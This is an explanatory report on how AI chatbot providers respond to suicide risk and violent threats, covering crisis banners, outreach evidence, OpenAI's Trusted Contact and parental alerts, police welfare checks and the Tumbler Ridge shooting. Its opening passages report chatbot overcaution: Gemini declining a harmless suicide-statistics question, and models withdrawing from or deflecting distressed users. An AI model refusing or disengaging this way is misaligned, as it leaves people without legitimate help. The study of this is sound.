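Safeguards can also stop a model from giving harmless help. In 2025, Ryan McBain and colleagues put 30 questions about suicide to three chatbots, and Gemini avoided even the question of how many Americans die by suicide each year. Claude seems to do this rarely. In Anthropic's tests, its models refused at most 0.075% of harmless requests about subjects such as suicide prevention research, though Anthropic wrote the requests itself and tested them as single messages.

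A model can withdraw from a user while remaining polite, which is harder to count than a refusal. Judd, Vaz and colleagues (2025), in *Independent Clinical Evaluation of General-Purpose LLM Responses to Signals of Suicide Risk*, had 43 therapists and trainees play fictional clients who revealed one more risk factor in each message. The more they revealed, the less likely the only model tested, the open model OLMo-2-32b, was to invite them to keep talking. Chu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Chatbots Accommodate*, found something similar in 110 people's weekly conversations with GPT-4.1. Over four weeks, the model asked distressed users fewer questions. When their distress came from within, the model also became more likely to set a boundary or refer them elsewhere.

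A test that checks only for a referral would give such replies full marks, but people who work with the users may disagree. For *Beyond "I Can't Help with That"*, Cha, Shukla and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 social workers, therapists and others who work with vulnerable young people. The interviewees broadly wanted chatbots to connect young people with human help. The researchers warn that a refusal can be one more barrier for a young person already reluctant to ask.

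A provider can look for signs of over-blocking in its aggregate data. More conversations may end right after the banner appears, or more users may rephrase the same question as fiction. Fewer people may mention suicide to the chatbot while just as many report suicidal thoughts in the questionnaire, which would suggest that people have stopped telling the chatbot about them. Nurses, bereaved parents and crime writers may also complain that the model won't answer them.

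Most of these signs also have an innocent explanation. Someone who leaves when the banner appears may be calling the number on it. The separate web links help show whether people are reaching the crisis service. If a new banner ends 10,000 more conversations a week, but the service receives only 200 more visits through its link, most of those people probably left without getting help there. The provider should then try a version in which the model gives the number and keeps talking, and repeat the comparison.

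## Contacting a user, a relative or the emergency services

A user who has already taken an overdose of pills needs help from someone outside the conversation, however good the reply. To involve that person, the provider has to single out her account. An aggregate finding can justify building a system that does this, but the provider needs evidence from a particular user's own conversation to justify contacting her.

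Before building anything, the provider should look at conversations in which the model replied well and offered a helpline, and estimate how many users still seemed to be in immediate danger at the end. If there are hardly any, it should keep improving the replies. If there are thousands, outreach may be worth building, provided that it does more good than harm. Let g be the average benefit of contact to a user who really is in danger, h the average harm to someone flagged by mistake, and p the precision of the flags after review. Contact is worthwhile only if

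p × g > (1 − p) × h, which means p > h / (g + h)

If a message to a friend does nine times as much good in a real case as harm in a false one, the classifier needs a precision above 10% to justify sending it. If a police visit does only three times as much good as harm, the classifier needs a precision above 25%. If contact doesn't help people in danger, it isn't justified even with a perfect classifier.

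### Whether contact helps

The best-known evidence for outreach is a San Francisco study in which Jerome Motto and Alan Bostrom followed 843 people who had been in hospital for depression or a suicidal crisis and had then declined further treatment. They randomly chose 389 to receive short, friendly letters from a member of staff who had interviewed them in hospital. The letters came at least four times a year for five years and asked for nothing. After two years, 1.8% of those who got letters had killed themselves (7 people), compared with 3.5% of the others (16 people). These numbers are small, and the gap had narrowed by the fifth year.

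Later trials have had less clear results. In 2015 Allison Milner and colleagues pooled trials of letters, postcards and phone calls. People who received them made fewer repeat attempts on average, but the trials didn't show a reliable fall in suicides. Katherine Comtois and colleagues sent supportive text messages to American soldiers and Marines who had had suicidal thoughts. They reported in 2019 that 9% of those who got the texts attempted suicide within a year, compared with 15% of those who didn't. The texts had no effect on the main outcomes the researchers had chosen in advance.

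A provider could copy this cheaply by sending a message to the account a day or two after a crisis, without learning who the user is. But Motto's patients had met the person who wrote to them, and the soldiers had agreed to take part. A chatbot user who has done neither might learn from the message that the company had kept a record of what he said.

Since 2017 the US Department of Veterans Affairs has used medical records to rank patients by their risk of suicide, in a programme called REACH VET. Staff at each hospital review the top 0.1% and contact those patients about their care. John McCarthy and colleagues found in 2021 that patients in the programme kept more appointments, made more safety plans and had fewer recorded suicide attempts, but they detected no fall in deaths. A chatbot provider can't expect the same results, because the veterans' hospitals already had the patients' records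 and could offer them treatment.

A trial that Gregory Simon and colleagues published in 2022 is closer to a provider's situation. They randomly assigned 18,882 outpatients at four American health systems who had reported frequent suicidal thoughts on a routine questionnaire. One group received online messages offering follow-up from a care manager, another received messages offering a short online course in coping with painful emotions, and the third got only its usual care. Over 18 months, 3.1% of the usual-care group harmed themselves, compared with 3.3% of those offered a care manager and 3.9% of those offered the course. Most people who received an offer didn't take it up. Nobody knows why the course did worse. Clinicians had designed it and it looked harmless, so a provider should test its own outreach on a small, randomly chosen group of consenting users before extending it to everyone.

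### How Trusted Contact works

OpenAI began offering adults a form of outreach in May 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) sets out the steps:

1. The user names one adult in ChatGPT's settings. That person has a week to accept the role.
2. Software looks for conversations about self-harm that suggest a serious risk.
3. If it finds one, ChatGPT tells the user that OpenAI may alert the contact. It encourages the user to get in touch with that person first, and suggests ways to begin.
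4. A small team of trained reviewers assesses the situation, with a target of under an hour.
5. If the reviewers also see a serious concern, the contact receives a short message asking them to check in.

According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, a conversation doesn't go to human review unless the user has seen the warning in step 3. This is the best part of the design because the user learns what may happen before anyone reads her words. She may then decide to phone her friend herself, which is better than an alert. The warning also gives her time to remove the contact from her settings, possibly during the review. OpenAI could prevent that by delaying removals for a day, but it would then alert someone an adult had just refused to involve.

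An hour is quick for a review team, but some suicidal crises develop faster. In a 2009 study by Eberhard Deisenhammer and colleagues, nearly half of 82 patients interviewed after a suicide attempt said they had first thought of that attempt no more than ten minutes before making it. The contact may also be asleep or at work when the message arrives. OpenAI tells users that the feature isn't an emergency service, so ChatGPT's own replies still have to provide the most urgent help.

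The alert contains no transcript. OpenAI's sample includes the user's name and a statement that they discussed suicide in a way that may indicate a serious safety concern. This keeps the details private, but it still discloses what most users would least want known, and the contact has to guess how urgent the danger is. In the sample, OpenAI advises anyone worried about immediate safety to call the emergency services, so a frightened friend may call the police even though OpenAI didn't. OpenAI could reduce that risk by letting users write a note for their contact in advance, such as "Ring me first, then ring my brother."

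### What advance consent solves and whom it misses

If a provider asks users in advance whom it may contact, they can choose who finds out, so they have less reason to stop confiding in the chatbot. Their consent also removes the American legal bar on telling relatives.

OpenAI hasn't published how many people have named a contact, how many alerts it has sent or what happened afterwards. The made-up provider from earlier shows why enrolment matters so much. It has 62,500 users in crisis, and its classifier catches 80% of them. Suppose that 5% of these users have named a contact, reviewers confirm 90% of the real cases they see, and half the contacts reach the user in time:

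62,500 × 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.5 = 1,125

The system would help at most 1.8% of the people in crisis. A perfect classifier would raise the number helped by only a quarter, while doubling enrolment would double it. Instead of leaving the option in a settings menu, the provider should therefore ask every adult once, at a calm moment, whether they want to name someone to contact in a crisis, and users must be free to say no.

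Many of the people in most danger still won't have named a contact. Some have nobody to name, some are hiding their thoughts from the people they would otherwise choose, and some first open an account in the middle of a crisis. OpenAI also doesn't offer the feature on business or university accounts, so a student who confides in ChatGPT through her university's subscription can't use it.

Trusted Contact wouldn't reach most people who are losing touch with reality either, because its alerts cover only suicide. Some people with bipolar disorder write plans, while they are well, for what others should do if they become manic. A provider could similarly let users describe their own warning signs and choose whom it should tell.

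### Alerts to parents

Since September 2025, OpenAI has alerted parents whose accounts are linked to their teenager's. Alerts are on by default once the accounts are linked. The teenager can unlink them at any time, but the parent will find out. OpenAI's *Introducing parental controls* (2025) accepts that the system will sometimes raise a false alarm and argues that this is better than staying silent. OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* says that trained reviewers check concerns about self-harm and disordered eating before a parent is alerted. Since July 2026, parents have also received an alert if OpenAI closes their child's account for breaking its rules on violence. Parents do not see the conversation in either case.

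A 13-year-old who links her account because her father insists hasn't consented in the way an adult does. Parents' responsibility for their children justifies some linking without that consent, but not in every family. If a girl writes that she wants to die because her father hits her, an alert to him could put her in more danger. Reviewers should be able to withhold the alert and connect her with a crisis line or a child protection service instead.

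In February 2026 OpenAI reported "encouraging engagement" with parental controls, but gave no number. The best outside evidence is the Youth AI Safety Institute's test, in which it received no alerts on more than a dozen newly linked accounts. Fowler (2026) adds in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that some of the test conversations lasted an hour. Across its wider testing, the institute received four alerts, all on accounts with weeks of conversations about sensitive subjects.

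The institute infers that the alerts depend more on an account's history than on the severity of what a teenager writes. Four alerts are too few to settle that, and the delay in activating new links may explain some of the missing alerts. If the institute is right, the design probably reduces false alarms but misses a teenager's first disclosure.

In the same tests, people posing as teenagers on accounts registered to adults sent ChatGPT about 1,000 prompts over a week, and it never moved them to its teen version. A teenager who lies about her age may therefore miss the protections meant for her. After the teen version launched in August, the share of replies that named a hotline also fell from 33% to 23% among prompts that clinicians thought called for a crisis resource. More of the replies encouraged the teenager to talk to a trusted adult, which is good advice, but a provider that alerts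 a parent should still give the child a hotline number.

### Sending help that nobody asked for

Crisis lines have decades of experience deciding when to send help without consent, and they seldom do. The American 988 line says that fewer than 2% of its calls involve the emergency services, and some of those callers agree. Madelyn Gould and colleagues (2016) examined 491 calls in which counsellors thought the caller was at imminent risk. Counsellors got the caller to cooperate in staying safe in about three-quarters of these calls, and sent emergency services without the caller's cooperation in about a quarter. Trans Lifeline, a crisis line run by transgender people, doesn't send emergency services without consent, because many of its callers fear the police.

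A counsellor can ask a caller where he is and whether he has the pills in his hand, then persuade him to put them in another room. An AI company's reviewer usually reads a transcript without speaking to the user, but the chatbot can ask those questions while the reviewer decides, and the company could offer to bring a human counsellor into the conversation. Talking to the person makes most emergency visits unnecessary, and a provider that calls the police from a transcript alone skips that step.

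Police welfare checks can end in death. In June 2020 a police officer in New Brunswick, Canada, shot dead Chantel Moore, a 26-year-old Indigenous woman, after a friend who lived elsewhere asked police to check on her. The officer said she had come towards him with a knife. About one in five of the people American police shot dead between 2015 and 2024 showed signs of mental illness, according to the *Washington Post*'s database. These figures don't give the risk of a single welfare check, because nobody counts how many end safely. The danger also differs greatly between countries.

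A visit that ends in hospital doesn't always help the person. In 2025 Natalia Emanuel, Pim Welle and Valentin Bolotnyy studied involuntary admissions in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, by comparing people who happened to be assessed by doctors more likely to admit them with people assessed by doctors less likely to. In cases where doctors might reasonably disagree, admission nearly doubled the chance of dying by suicide or overdose within three months. The result applies to many of the ambiguous cases a classifier would find, but not to someone who has just taken an overdose and needs an ambulance. Facebook's count of visits by first responders therefore doesn't show how many of those visits helped.

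A provider should call the emergency services for a suicidal adult only if the person appears to have begun an attempt or to be about to, gentler contact has failed or would take too long, and the provider has good reason to think it knows where the person is. It should ask for an ambulance or a mental health crisis team where one exists. Police in England and Wales increasingly decline welfare checks unless there is an immediate risk of death or serious harm, so they may not visit in response to a vague report from a company in California.

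### What the companies say they do

In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) said the company wasn't referring self-harm cases to the police, to respect users' privacy. A month later, OpenAI said it was working out when to contact the emergency services if it detected an imminent threat to a teenager's life and couldn't reach a parent. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026), published in April, describes police referrals only for danger to others. It says ChatGPT directs suicidal users to crisis services and, in the most serious cases, tells them to seek emergency help. For adults, OpenAI's published position therefore seems much the same as in 2025, with Trusted Contact as the main addition.

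The police can also contact the company, for instance after a call from a worried relative. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* reports 28 emergency government requests for user data in the first half of 2026.

Anthropic's protocol on suicide and self-harm relies on Claude's replies and the crisis banner. When a concern reaches the company in another way, such as a report from a third party, staff follow internal procedures and judge how specific and imminent the risk is. The protocol doesn't mention contacting relatives or the police, and because Claude.ai is for adults only, Anthropic has no parental contacts to alert.

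Google's general rules let it give information to a government agency if it reasonably believes this could prevent death or serious physical harm. The rules cover all its services and don't explain how staff would learn that a Gemini user is suicidal. When Meta announced its Instagram search alerts in February 2026, it said it was preparing similar alerts for teenagers' conversations with its AI. Character.AI began sending parents a weekly email listing the characters their child talked to and for how long, but not what they said. Then, in November 2025, it stopped under-18s from having open-ended chats with its characters. None of these measures makes clear to an adult user when a stranger might read his messages and call someone.

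### When the danger is to other people

When a user threatens someone else, the decision to alert others can't depend on the user's consent, because the person in danger hasn't agreed to bear the risk. The provider may have to act without warning the user, since a warning could prompt an earlier attack. But it will sometimes mistake people who are only angry or writing a thriller for real threats, so it needs a threshold for acting, and the one OpenAI used in 2025 failed.

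In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the ChatGPT account of a teenager in British Columbia, and a human reviewer examined it. Associated Press' *Canada school shooter's ChatGPT account flagged months ago* (2026) reports that the company considered telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, decided that the activity didn't meet its threshold for doing so, and banned the account. On 10 February 2026 the user, who was 18, killed her mother and stepbrother at home in Tumbler Ridge. She then killed an educational assistant and five children at her former school before killing herself. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that about 25 people were injured.

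Two weeks later, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister. The reviewers hadn't found "credible and imminent planning". OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without naming a target, a method and a time. Under the new criteria, it would have referred the account. OpenAI also promised a direct line to the Canadian police.

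According to the letter, OpenAI had begun refining its criteria with outside experts several months earlier. If it had adopted the refined criteria before February and applied them to accounts it had already banned for violence, it might have found this account in time. A provider that lowers its threshold should review past cases that fell just short of the old threshold.

According to the letter, the shooter also had a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI found only after the police had released her name. A ban without a referral can make things worse, because the company stops seeing the user's messages and nobody else has been told to look. A referral might have helped here by telling the police about the conversations. Canadian police said after the shooting that they had already visited the home over mental health concerns and had once seized guns there, which they later returned. But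 nobody can say whether they would have acted on an eight-month-old warning that named no target.

The New York Times (2026) reports that survivors filed 30 new lawsuits in early September. British Columbia sued OpenAI later that month. Its complaint alleges that OpenAI's leaders, including Sam Altman, overruled safety staff who wanted to call the police (Bot Mutiny, *B.C. Sues OpenAI Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting*, 2026). The province wants money for costs such as a replacement school, and a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. OpenAI has disputed similar allegations about how it made the decision not to call the police.

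OpenAI made over 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September, according to a company post from 30 October described in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026). That is about 15 a week for a service with over a billion weekly users. In the post, OpenAI doesn't say how many referrals concerned real threats or how many led to a police visit. Rijo points out in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (2026) that OpenAI gave no earlier figure, so outsiders can't tell whether the new criteria changed much.

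In the same post, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT will be able to end a conversation automatically if the user seems fixated on violence, and that the company may pause the user's account if this happens repeatedly. These measures could interrupt someone who is talking himself into an attack, but they could also cut off someone who is suicidal as well as violent, as the Tumbler Ridge shooter may have been. ChatGPT should give that user a crisis line before it ends the chat, and a human should review the account before OpenAI pauses it.

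### Records and complaints

Outsiders are still trying to find out how OpenAI made its decision in June 2025. British Columbia's attorney general said the company had refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). The province's privacy commissioner ordered OpenAI to produce documents, and the company has asked a court to review the order (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting*, 2026). OpenAI may have good legal reasons in both cases, since a chat history can expose other people too. But a provider that wants the public to trust its judgment needs records that an independent reviewer can inspect.

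For each case that reaches a human, the provider should record when the software flagged it, what the reviewer decided and why, whom the provider contacted and exactly what it told them. It should also record the cases in which it did nothing, because those are the cases a later inquiry will examine. The record doesn't need to include the whole conversation. OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026. The report would be much more useful if it gave the number of flags, reviews and referrals, the time each step took, and how often the police or a trusted contact found that nothing was wrong. OpenAI could learn the last figure for Trusted Contact by asking the user and the contact a week later whether the message had helped.

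A false alarm can end a friendship or bring armed police to the door, so users also need a way to complain. OpenAI lets people appeal bans, but for Trusted Contact its help page invites users to send feedback through a chat button, which is a poor substitute for an appeal. After any alert or referral, the provider should tell the user what it disclosed and to whom, waiting only if the police ask for a delay or if doing so would endanger someone. Someone outside the review team should hear the complaint. If the complaint succeeds, the provider should tell whoever received the alert that it was wrong. It should also delete the flag, because software that considers an account's history could otherwise use the mistake as grounds for another alert.
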